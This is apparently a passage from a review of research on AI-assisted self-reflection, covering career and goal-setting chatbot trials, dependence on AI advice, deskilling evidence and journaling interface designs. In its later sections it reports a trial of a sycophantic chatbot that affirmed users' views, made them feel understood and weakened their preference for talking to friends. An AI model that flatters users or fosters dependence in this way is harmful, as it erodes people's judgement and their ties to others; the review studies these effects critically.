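Everyone in these two studies used AI. To find out what the AI adds or takes away, researchers have to compare people who reflect with it to people who reflect without it.

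*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports a randomized trial of career reflection by Serena Soh and colleagues. Young adults either talked to a GPT-4o chatbot or answered nearly identical questions in an online form. Over four days, they chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with 277 people recruited online, 224 of whom finished. In the second study, both groups wrote about 1,400 words each, so the chatbot did not lead people to write less.

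The program was meant to help people explore careers and commit to one. In the larger study, people who used the chatbot ended up less committed than people who filled in the form.

| Outcome | Effect of the chatbot (β) |
|---|---|
| Exploring a chosen path in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with a commitment | −0.07 |
| Making a career commitment | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
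| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

Each β is a standardised coefficient. If the researchers standardised both the group and the outcome, a β of −0.07 means a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Effects this small would not be noticeable in one person, though they could matter across millions of users.

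One reading is that the chatbot left people healthily open. The participants in this study were 25 on average, and many of them could expect to change direction. Psychologists who study identity have long regarded commitments made without real exploration as less mature than those that follow it. People in the chatbot group were more flexible at the end and explored more careers a month later, which is the largest difference in the table. A good careers adviser might also leave a client less sure of a plan, and would be right to do so if the plan was poor.

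The trial's researchers suggest a less favourable reading, based on self-determination theory, which holds that people stand by choices more firmly when they make them freely. Someone who reflects by answering a chatbot may feel less ownership of her reflections than someone who writes alone. The lower scores for identifying with a commitment fit this explanation best, because they measure whether a person feels that a choice is her own. The lower sense of purpose also fits it better than it fits healthy openness. So does the fall in exploring a chosen path in depth, since an open-minded person would still look closely at the option she currently prefers.

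On balance, weakened ownership explains more of the results in the table, but it depends on how far participants felt their reflections were their own, which the trial did not measure. In the first study, the chatbot wrote the closing summary of each person's reflections, and in the second it asked them to write their own. If people lost ownership because the AI had written their conclusions, the effect should have been clearer in the first study, yet the differences between the groups reached significance only in the second. This is only weak evidence against that simple version of the explanation, because the first study was smaller and its participants were younger.

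The chatbot itself may also have contributed, since Nepal and colleagues audited its conversations and found more doubt among people it had asked more often to make a decision. Whichever explanation is right, commitment is a poor measure of benefit unless researchers also check whether the plan was worth committing to. A follow-up after a year or two could compare how happy the groups were with their chosen careers, including the people who changed their minds.

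### Goals that people regard as their own

A second trial came much closer to measuring ownership. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting goals for the coming month. One group talked to "Leon", a career coach built on Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and the third only typed in their goals. The analysis covers the 323 people who came back two weeks later and passed the attention checks.

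The researchers measured self-concordance, which is how far people pursue a goal for reasons of their own. Participants rated four motives for each goal from 1 to 5, and the score is:

self-concordance = (enjoyment + personal importance) − (guilt + outside pressure)

Suppose someone decides to apply for a promotion. She rates her enjoyment of the prospect at 2, its importance to her at 4, the guilt she would feel about not trying at 3, and pressure from her family at 4. Her score is (2 + 4) − (3 + 4) = −1, on a scale from −8 to +8. This suggests that the goal is not quite her own, even if she thought of it herself, wrote it down and chose it freely from several others.

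Neither self-concordance nor commitment to the goals differed detectably between the three groups. This result is compatible with the loss of around 0.14 standard deviations in the career trial. With about 107 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 0.27 standard deviations either way, so a loss that small could easily have gone undetected.

People who used Leon, the AI coach, wrote much more specific goals. On a specificity scale from 0 to 4, their goals averaged 2.04, compared with 0.85 for people who used the questionnaire and 0.75 for those with no support. Participants worked out the wording with Leon, so the AI partly wrote the goals, but the goals still scored no lower on self-concordance.

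About 40% of the goals in the coaching group had nothing to do with work, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group and 13% in the group with no support, although everyone was told to set career goals. The coach was told to follow users' priorities if they resisted the career theme. People who set at least one goal outside work had higher self-concordance than others in the coaching group. They were not a random sample, but the result suggests that a conversation can bring out concerns that a form leaves no room for.

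People who used the coach also agreed more strongly than those in either of the other groups that they would have to answer to the system for reaching their goals. Feeling accountable to the system was unrelated to regarding a goal as one's own (correlation of −0.01), so a person can feel that she has to report to software and still want the goal for her own reasons.

Progress after two weeks averaged 3.45 out of 7 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Only the difference between the coach and no support was significant. Taken at face value, the questionnaire produced about three quarters of the coach's gain over no support. The questionnaire's average may be inflated, because people had to spend at least 20 minutes on it and 53 gave up during the first session. Those who persisted may have been more determined to begin with.

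AI guidance can also strengthen people's feeling of being in charge. In *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, a conference poster on 111 university students in China, Wen and Ma (2026) report that an AI-guided exercise improved students' sense of agency, authenticity and clarity about their values. Written prompts improved the quality of their reasoning more. If that pattern holds up, the tool that makes people feel most in charge of their reflections may not be the one that helps them reason best.

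### What the questions leave out

Ratings of ownership and commitment give little information about the reflections themselves. Akturan, Paslı and Guraya (2026) examined the content of reflections in *A qualitative thematic comparative analysis of independent and AI-supported clinical reflections*, a study of 39 medical interns in the emergency department of a Turkish university hospital. Twenty-one interns wrote by hand about a meaningful case, and 18 discussed one with a chatbot built on GPT-5. Both groups followed the same sequence, from describing the event and their feelings to analysing it and planning what to do next time. The researchers coded only the interns' own words.

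Compared with interns who used the chatbot, those who wrote alone more often questioned their assumptions, weighed ethical problems and considered how the hospital worked. One blamed "poor communication between departments." Another wrote that no patient should suffer "because of someone's stubbornness." Interns who used the chatbot described their emotions more fully and explored why they felt as they did.

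The chatbot had instructions to ask one open question at a time and leave the meaning to the intern. Its reflections still followed a pattern, because it kept returning to questions such as "How did this experience affect you?", which invite answers about feelings. An intern who might have gone on to complain about the radiology department gets another question first. Scaffolding leaves the conclusion to the user, but it can still influence which conclusions she considers. For the woman with the journal app, a series of sensitive questions about her anger could keep her from noticing that the clinic only offers appointments during working hours.

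This evidence is weak, however. The interns' hospital rotations determined which group they were in, and the groups prepared differently. Those who wrote alone had a three-hour refresher on reflective writing and an hour to write, while the others spent part of their preparation learning to use the software. A handwritten essay also leaves more room for an extended argument than a series of typed answers. The researchers compared patterns across the texts but did not count how often each occurred, and they almost certainly knew which texts came from a chat.

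Part of the finding is also true by definition. Akturan and colleagues credit the interns who wrote alone with more autonomous meaning-making, partly because they raised issues without a prompt, but these interns had no chatbot to prompt them. The difference in subject matter is more informative, because interns could have discussed ethics in either format and those who wrote alone did so more.

### The same idea as a question and as an interpretation

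None of these studies presented the same idea both as a question and as an interpretation, then looked at how people later reflected without help. The gratitude experiment came closest, but its questions and suggested sentences contained different ideas. In the career trial and the interns' study, the AI mainly asked questions, so the results are more informative about being questioned by software than about being told what an experience means. Yang and colleagues studied supplied interpretations, but every participant received one.

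An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to one of four replies. After the woman's entry about the phone call, the app would show one of the following:

- An interpretation: "You resent caring for your mother, and your sister got the anger."
- The same idea as a question: "Could some of that anger have been about caring for your mother?"
- An open question: "What else was on your mind when you snapped?"
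- No reply, only the saved entry.

The replies would have to appear in the same place and after the same delay. Comparing the first two would show what difference the form makes, since both mention the mother. The second and third differ mainly in whether the AI introduces an idea of its own. The fourth is the ordinary journal that the others need to improve on.

Participants would write down their own explanation before they saw any reply, and afterwards rate how much it felt like their own. A month later, they would write, without using AI, about a different quarrel. Coders who did not know which reply each person had received would judge how well the new entry connected the event to the writer's feelings, values and past, and whether it repeated the AI's earlier idea.

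People who received interpretations might report less ownership at first but reflect just as well a month later. The loss would then be a brief discomfort, perhaps worth accepting for the relief. It would be more troubling if they reported strong ownership but their later entries kept using the AI's old idea to explain new quarrels, because a survey taken straight after the session would have missed the problem. They might also reflect better than everyone else, if they had learned a reusable way of thinking from a good interpretation.

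Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one on Bui and colleagues' ownership slider, researchers would need about 190 people in each group at the end. In the goal-setting trial, about a quarter of those who completed the first session were missing from the final analysis two weeks later. With the same loss, researchers would have to start with roughly 1,000 people, about twice as many as Schimpf and colleagues recruited.

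## Dependence on AI advice over time

Until someone runs such an experiment, evidence about lasting effects must come from chat histories, trials that run for days or weeks, and research on other skills. These sources measure different things, which people often group under the term "dependence".

Suppose the woman opens her journal app every evening for a year. That is frequent use, but many people write in paper diaries just as often. She is dependent on the app if she turns to it by default when something upsets her, or finds it hard to make sense of her own behaviour without it. She is emotionally attached if she feels close to it and would miss it. She has lost a skill, or been deskilled, if she is worse at interpreting her experiences than she was a year ago. These often occur together, but they don't have to. Drivers depend on satnavs that irritate them, and someone can be fond of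 an app and still manage well without it. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on neglected AI risks, also treats addiction and deskilling as separate problems.

### Oracle requests in real chats

Cheng and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how people use chatbots for personal questions. They counted oracle requests, in which people ask AI to interpret or decide for them, in two public collections of chats and in the chat histories that 52 people donated. The public collections are WildChat, which has ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, which has 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people sent to various models.

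Estimates of how common these requests are depend heavily on whose chats the researchers count. In WildChat, they found only about 11,000 messages with a subjective personal question of any kind among 1.8 million English conversations. Among the donors, oracle requests alone made up 13% of all messages in the most recent period. But the team had recruited donors who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had at least 50 past conversations. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, so their rate can't represent the average user's.

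In both public collections, more than 90% of personal questions about understanding people or judging what is right were oracle requests. For personal questions about choosing an action or writing something, the share was about half. This partly reflects how people talk. Someone puzzled by her own behaviour will usually type "Why did I snap at my sister?" Few people would think to ask for a list of common reasons, even if a list would suit them better.

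Requests for interpretation also seem to be increasing. In WildChat, their share of labelled prompts rose over the period (*r* = 0.65). The trend appears steadier in the donors' histories, which contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues divided the histories into three-month periods and found a correlation of 0.80 between the date and the oracle share of personal questions. For requests to interpret oneself or someone else, the correlation was 0.92. Requests for possible approaches, which leave the decision to the user, became less common (*r* = −0.63). These correlations measure how steadily the shares changed, not by how much.

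The first period of the donors' record contains only 82 messages from 3 people, while the last contains 23,714 from all 52. Oracle requests rose from 7.3% of messages (six messages) in the first period to 13.0% in the last, but the trend was not statistically significant. People who were already using ChatGPT in December 2022 probably differ from those who started later, so part of the trend may come from new people joining.

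Only some kinds of request became more common. Over the last two years of the data, the odds that a message about relationships asked AI to write something fell by 59% a year, while the odds that it asked for a judgement rose by 31% a year. Requests for decisions rose in messages about work but not in those about relationships. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations also found growing potential for disempowerment, so heavy users are probably handing over more of some kinds of judgement. But a count of requests can't show dependence, because someone who asks for an interpretation every day may still be able to do without one.

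### What people think they ask for

People can't easily correct a habit they haven't noticed. Before donating their histories, the 52 donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 correctly named the role they gave it most often. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, although it was the most common role in their data. They ranked "deliberator" (asking for considerations without a verdict) second, but it was second to last in the data.

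Some of these mistakes are understandable. Even the expert annotators often disagreed about the labels, so a donor may remember asking for options in a conversation that the model labeled as a request for a decision. The survey's wording may also have mattered, since "Decide what I should do" is less flattering than "Help me get more information to make a judgment". But the mistakes were mostly underreports of oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for other roles.

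Many donors were surprised by the analysis of their chats. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Twenty-three felt they used AI too much. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on it less for answers of this kind, 7 wanted to use AI more, and 6 planned no change. The researchers did not check whether anyone followed through.

Two donors' comments are better evidence of dependence than any of the counts. One said that asking AI to help them work something out for themselves "never felt like an option". Another said, "Right now I just type what comes to my head." Both describe turning to the tool by default. Donors' most common reasons for choosing AI were that it was available when they needed it (81%) and that it was faster or easier than asking a person (65%), which suggests how such a default could form.

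### Why people ask for verdicts

To test whether people ask more of AI than of each other, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a real decision, such as whether to ask for a raise or to contact someone they had lost touch with, in conversations of six to eight turns. The researchers told about half of the participants that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages people sent to the AI and 11.1% of those they sent to the supposed human.

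The supposed human was a language model that the researchers had instructed to act like an ordinary participant, so the two groups differed in how their partner wrote as well as in what they believed about it. People's opening messages help to separate these explanations because people wrote them before seeing any reply. Oracle requests made up 29.7% of opening messages in the AI group and 26.4% in the other group, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference between the groups therefore appeared after the partner started answering, which suggests that the replies mattered at least as much as people's beliefs about AI. Beliefs could still have played a part later, for instance if people felt rude pressing a stranger for a verdict.

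Participants reported which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Both groups changed their minds by about the same amount, even though one group made more requests.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that provides firmer evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects what people ask of it. Researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics every other day with one of three chatbots. The sycophantic one affirmed their views, the challenging one questioned them, and the balanced one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Cheng and colleagues later analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of these people.

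| Chatbot | Oracle requests as a share of messages |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% |
| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced | 4.4% |

The average person sent about 94 messages, so those with a sycophantic or challenging chatbot made roughly one more oracle request over three weeks than those with the balanced one. The effect is small, but people were assigned at random, so the chatbots' behaviour caused it. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because the challenging chatbot had the same effect. Both chatbots took sides and gave more verdicts and interpretations than the balanced one. People may have learned what their chatbot offered and asked for more of it.

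In the sycophantic group, the share of oracle requests rose over the three weeks (*r* = 0.62), mainly because people asked for more interpretations. In the balanced group, the rise was not significant (*r* = 0.40). With only about a dozen time points, these correlations are too close to show that requests grew faster in one group than the other. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to behave in distinct ways, so differences between commercial chatbots may have smaller effects.

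### Following advice and feeling understood

People who ask for a decision may not follow it. Research on people who follow software too readily predates chatbots. In 2019, Banker and Khetani's *Algorithm Overdependence* described five experiments in which consumers deferred to inferior recommendations because they believed that algorithms had more expertise. Earlier researchers had mostly worried about the opposite problem, that people ignore good algorithmic advice and trust their intuition. The 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they concerned consumer choices, in which researchers can deliberately make one option worse. Researchers can't do the same with interpretations of a phone call.

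In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests that many people will say they followed advice if a researcher asks. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's influence on personal matters than the 75.6% figure.

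People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that was costly, consequential or hard to reverse. They were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which counts against the idea that they only reported things they would have done anyway. But the trial did not compare them with people who consulted a friend or thought the problem through alone, so it can't show that people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than anyone else's.

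The advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the gap had disappeared by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting harm either, although they filtered out potentially harmful replies, and each person had only one conversation.

Repeated conversations seem to make people more receptive to a chatbot's advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version kept no information about the user between days, another had access to earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a survey. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. Personalisation neither made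 closeness grow faster nor led people to accept more impossible suggestions in a final test of over-reliance.

After the five days, participants in two of the groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than at the start. Those whose chatbot used the survey profile remained as comfortable with friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a bank of facts seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person, but this is a guess. The study also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether discussing relationships for five days would have had the same effect without a chatbot.

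The three-week trial provides similar evidence. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the balanced one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Feeling understood is at most an early sign of attachment.

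People can become attached to a chatbot and follow its advice without losing any ability to think for themselves, as they often do with a wise aunt.

### Skills that people stop practising

The argument that interpretive ability declines rests on three assumptions: that interpreting one's life is a skill maintained by practice, that the tool takes away some of that practice, and that the rest of life doesn't replace it. Most of the relevant evidence is about other skills.

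In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. A third group used a version that gave hints but not answers. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, this group solved 127% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and the two groups did about equally well on the exam.

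The students were learning new material, so the experiment did not test whether people lose a skill they already have. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, distinguishes this loss, called deskilling, from "never-skilling", in which someone fails to acquire an ability. In guided reflection, never-skilling is mainly a concern for teenagers, who are still learning to explain themselves, while the concern for the woman with the journal app is deskilling.

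Experiments in 2026 tested adults after much shorter exposure. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning. *When AI performs, what remains?* also describes a randomised study of 52 software developers who learned a new programming library and then took a quiz.

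| Unaided test | Earlier AI help | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| Reading questions solved | 76% | 89% |
| Reading questions skipped | 8% | 1% |
| Score on the programming quiz | About 50% | 67% |

The fraction and reading results are very unlikely to reflect a loss of ability, because fifteen minutes is too short a time to lose a skill like reading. The groups without AI had just had more practice, and the groups with AI may have stopped trying as hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that once AI has answered several questions in seconds, people expect quick answers, so unaided work feels like more effort than before. They tested people immediately, and the effect could have worn off within hours.

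How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the larger fractions experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's later performance depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

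Not every experiment finds a loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people analysed a workplace problem with AI help, then answered questions about it without the AI. They did no worse than people who had never had the AI, and those with less education did slightly better. But because the questions were about the same problem, participants may have remembered the AI's analysis without becoming any better at analysing problems. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), AI help that withholds answers has prevented losses in earlier research but has not left people better than those who never used AI.

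Evidence from longer use is scarce. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a study in which people's accuracy on new items, tested just after they had used AI, declined over several weeks. In the most discussed case of deskilling, some hospitals introduced AI to help with colonoscopies, and experienced doctors working without it then found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The researchers compared procedures before and after the AI arrived, although *Brainrot* describes the comparison as randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that other performance measures did not fall significantly. The same review adds that a large body of research on earlier technologies points away from deskilling.

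Together, these studies provide strong evidence that people learn less when AI does the exercises for them, but much weaker evidence that adults lose abilities they already have.

### Arithmetic, map-reading and interpreting a life

As Moran argues, only the woman can make up her mind about how she and her sister share the driving. If she became worse at this kind of interpretation, no tool could do it for her. Arithmetic is different because a fraction problem has the same answer whether a person or a calculator works it out, so someone who has forgotten long division loses little as long as she has a phone.

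This makes the loss more serious if it happens, but other differences from arithmetic make it less likely. Students improve at fractions because they find out which answers were wrong, whereas people seldom find out whether they were right about why they snapped at someone. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the stockings suggests that adults are poor at identifying what caused their own behaviour, even after decades of practice. If practice improves this part of the skill so little, a lack of practice may not damage it much. Practice can help her more with deciding what she thinks is fair, because she can learn from defending her view to other people.

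A person who always waits for the app to explain her bad moods may pay less attention to what happened before each one. She would then know less about herself, even if she could still reflect as well as ever and give a friend good advice about a quarrel. Similarly, a driver who follows spoken directions may pay little attention to the streets, and after a year she may still not know her way around town, even if she can read a map as well as before.

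The comparison with satnavs is also limited, because people can stop reading maps altogether but nobody stops interpreting their own life. The woman still has to explain herself to her sister, and she still complains to colleagues and lies awake thinking. Ten minutes a night with an app replaces only a little of this. AI would replace much more of it for someone who talks to few people, or who consults a chatbot after every awkward conversation.

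People can also learn to interpret their own experiences from the interpretations an app supplies. If the app points out several times that the woman is short-tempered after bad nights, she may start to check for this herself before she blames anyone. Students can learn from worked examples in a similar way if they study the steps and don't just copy the answer. The app's explanation would help her learn more if it cited the entries it was based on, because she could then see how to look for a pattern.

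Users' patience may be at greater risk than their ability to interpret. If Liu and colleagues are right that quick answers change how long people expect a task to take, someone whose app usually explains her day in seconds could start to feel that three minutes in front of a blank page is a failure. She might ask for an explanation before she has tried to form one, and each request would make the next more likely. She would then depend on the app without having lost any skill. This dependence would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, since she would only have to get used to waiting again.

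### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured whether people become worse at interpreting their own lives after relying on AI to do it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, counts 48 papers that raise concerns about confidence, reflection or meaning-making. This count reflects concern among researchers and doesn't measure how many users have lost any of these.

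People's confidence in their own ability would be a poor substitute for a test of it. The same review describes a study of chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health. Users became more confident but overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and put off seeking medical help.

*Stop Writing for Me* (2026), the closest research on how people reflect after AI is taken away, describes a journaling tool that asked actors questions about the characters they were playing. After the researchers removed the AI, the actors reported that they tended to remember its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions, with an average rating of 4.87 out of 7. The paper treats this as a lasting habit, but the rating is less than one point above the middle of the scale, and the actors were judging themselves. They were also interpreting fictional people, and the tool gave them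 no interpretations to rely on.

*Moving Beyond Review* (2026) is closer to everyday experience. Students wrote about a time when things had not gone as planned at work, then used an AI tool to practise reflective writing. One survey item measured whether they assumed the tool would improve their reflections in the long run. Students who agreed were making a prediction, and writing a better reflective essay is only part of understanding what happened.

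A direct test would need measures that don't require a correct interpretation. Researchers could ask people to explain a recent event without AI, then record how long they kept trying, how many explanations they considered, and whether they changed their minds when a later event didn't fit. Some explanations can also be tested. If the woman is right that the drives to the clinic cause her bad temper, she should be more irritable on clinic days than on other days when she has slept equally badly. Short daily mood ratings could show whether she is.

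Researchers would have to take these measures before people started using an interpreting app, after about six months of use, and again a few weeks after they stopped. They would also need to randomly assign some people to keep a plain journal for the same period, because the way people reflect can change in half a year for other reasons. If the app's users gave up sooner in the first week without it but recovered by the fourth, the problem would be habit. A gap that persisted would be the first real evidence of lost skill in adults. Researchers would need to follow teenagers for several years to find out whether they fail to develop the ability at all.

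## Interface designs that keep the user interpreting

Designers have to build reflection tools before anyone knows whether long use weakens people's ability to interpret their own lives. Some try to reduce the risk through the interface, which determines when interpretations appear, how many appear at once and what the user has to do with them. The sentence about resentment might affect the woman differently if she had written her own explanation first, or if the tool had shown her that sentence as one of three guesses.

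### Five principles and six apps

Kim and colleagues turned their philosophical sources into a set of design principles called the Reflective Agency Framework. In plain words, the principles are:

1. The user starts the reflection, and its insights come from her (internal origination).
2. The tool helps more when she needs it and steps back when she doesn't (calibrated responsiveness).
3. The tool leaves room for several interpretations (reflective ambiguity).
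4. She can see how the tool arrived at its output (transparency of mediation).
5. The tool helps her connect her reflections over time and compare them with her values, and sometimes challenges her (self-continuity and ethical flourishing).

These principles can conflict. An app can't detect whether the woman needs help tonight unless it monitors her mood, and if it steps in because she seems upset, she hasn't started the reflection herself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that responsive systems often need a lot of personal data, and that following every principle may not suit every user.

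Six existing apps were compared by reading their documentation and marketing, using each one, and sorting its features by whether the user or the system took the lead.

| App | What leaves the interpreting to the user | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Day One | She starts each entry and decides what it means | Very little, though some people may struggle to begin and the app adds no new insight |
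| Mindsera | It asks permission before giving extra help, and introduces its features one by one | It summarises her mental state automatically and doesn't explain how |
| Replika | It encourages reflection through conversation | It adapts to her mood, which it may misread, and can seem like a co-author |
| Rosebud | Its prompts are optional and she can write freely | An AI overview follows as soon as she finishes |
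| Wysa | Its exchanges are structured and predictable | It answers ongoing stress with a gratitude list by default, which may bypass the cause |
| Youper | It offers reflections only when she asks | She can reply only by multiple choice, and a dashboard turns her feelings into trends |

No app does well on every principle. Mindsera interprets the most, but it also does the most to connect today's entry with earlier ones. Youper waits for a request, but users who can answer only by multiple choice have little room to say what they mean. None of the six apps clearly told users during a session that they were dealing with AI, although Wysa did if asked. This comparison describes features, which may have changed since, and doesn't measure their effects on users.

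Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to start reflecting always or mostly by themselves, and 17 valued tools that leave room for personal interpretation. But only one wanted to interpret everything without AI. Ten would consider its perspectives alongside their own, eight would often reflect on its interpretations, and one would rely heavily on it to make sense of their experiences. Four chose to receive feedback "only when I ask for it", while nine chose a daily summary and nine a weekly one. This counts somewhat against the first principle, since most of these users apparently wanted some interpretations without having to ask.

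Participants were less happy for AI to change their own words. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their thoughts. Eleven were open to suggestions but wanted the final say over what went into the record.

All 20 respondents found AI helpful for expanding entries, and 15 found it helpful for condensing them. Kim and colleagues take this as support for keeping interpretation open. But the survey listed both "interpretations" and "prompts" as examples of expanding, so the result can't show that people prefer questions to interpretations. The sample was also small and left out everyone who had avoided AI journals.

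### Augmentiary, step by step

Augmentiary combines several of these ideas in one interface, partly in response to problems with its first version. That version, which EXPC Lab built as an experiment, rewrote the user's whole diary entry in the first person. The user chose one of five perspectives, such as "realistic" or "accepting", and one of five tones. Eight regular diarists in their twenties each used it about 11 times over three days.

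Users accepted rewrites that matched their facts and intentions, and rejected those that distorted them. One was pleased to find words "I actually wanted to use but couldn't think of". Another had written about not feeling sleepy, and the software suggested that this could be a sign of overwork, which the writer hadn't considered but found plausible. Four complained that the rewrites offered little insight. This is a dilemma for designers, because an interpretation close to what the user already thinks is easy to accept but may add nothing. Two people who had engaged little with the rewrites struggled to see them as their own.

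In the redesigned tool, the woman would go through these steps:

1. She writes about the phone call. The interpretation feature stays hidden until she has written a certain amount, so her two sentences would probably not be enough.
2. She selects a passage, such as "I snapped at her before she had finished", and asks for either new perspectives on it or connections to her past entries.
3. If she asks for perspectives, the software picks three of nine approaches to making meaning and writes a short first-person interpretation from each. She might see "Maybe I was too tired to listen…", "Perhaps I want her to notice how much I do…" and "It could be that I hear criticism when she only asks a question…"
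4. She picks one, or none. The software adds her choice after her own sentence and highlights it, like a marker pen, without changing what she wrote.
5. The suggestion breaks off in an ellipsis, so she has to finish it. The highlight fades as she rewrites the words.

Because she writes first, she has her own explanation to compare with the software's. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence for this order from *DiaryMate* (2024), a ten-day study of 24 people who wrote journals with a language model. Suggestions preserved people's sense of authorship better when they came after writing rather than during it. Seeing three interpretations together also makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a finding, although all three could share a wrong assumption. For example, all three could be about sisters when the real cause was four hours of sleep.

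EXPC Lab then had 25 people use the new version for four weeks and interviewed them after the second and fourth weeks. They were 25 years old on average, already motivated to keep a journal, and nearly all familiar with language models. Most said the suggestions helped when their thinking was stuck. They often took a fragment, rewrote it and added context. Some found that positive suggestions interrupted a run of bleak thoughts, but others found them premature for something so serious. The fading highlight motivated some people to keep writing until more of the text was theirs.

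Some participants also worried that they would start seeking only comfort. They chose both the passage and the suggestion, so they could keep choosing whatever agreed with them. The woman could accept "I was too tired" every night and never ask whether the driving is fair. Giving her more control would not help, because she would already be making the choices. EXPC Lab proposes that when someone keeps choosing the same kind of perspective, the software could offer a less familiar one and explain why. This would take away a little of the user's control to keep her reflections from narrowing.

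The study had no control group, so it can't show that people reflected better with Augmentiary than they would have with a plain journal. Some participants thought they would have reached the same conclusions without the AI, only later. The interviews also can't separate the effect of the ellipsis from that of the highlight or the three options. Participants may also have softened their criticism because they were talking to the lab that built the tool.

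The highlight has its own weakness because it responds to typing. The woman could replace every word of "I want her to notice how much I do" without asking herself whether it is true. Once the highlight is gone, nothing on the page shows that software suggested the idea. A simple fix would be a small permanent mark that opens the original suggestion.

### Questions and deliberate ambiguity

Other designs change one feature at a time. The table applies seven of them to the woman's entry.

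| Design | What she might see |
|---|---|
| A question instead of a statement | "What was going on just before you snapped?" |
| Deliberate ambiguity | A chart of the week's sleep, clinic visits and phone calls, without a caption |
| Evidence for an interpretation | "This draws on your entries of 3 and 9 March. On 14 March you enjoyed the drive." |
| Easy correction | A "That's not it" button |
| Added friction | "Write your own explanation before you see mine." |
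| Fading support | In the third month: "What would you ask yourself about this?" |
| A report on her own use | "You asked for 14 explanations this month. You wrote your own first for 3 of them." |

A question is supposed to direct the person's attention and leave the conclusion to her. In the gratitude-writing experiment, ownership was somewhat higher with questions than with suggested wording. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people judged the logic of arguments better when AI explanations were phrased as questions. That result applies only loosely to a quarrel with a sister, because arguments, unlike quarrels, can be valid or invalid.

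*Actor's Note* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed trial of question-only journaling. It studied 29 actors who kept diaries in the voice of a character they were rehearsing. After two days of writing alone, they spent six days with AI-generated questions and six without, in random order. On each day with AI, they received three questions based on the script, such as "What small habits reveal your personality?", which they could edit, skip or replace. The actors wrote every entry themselves, and they later remembered the AI's style of questioning.

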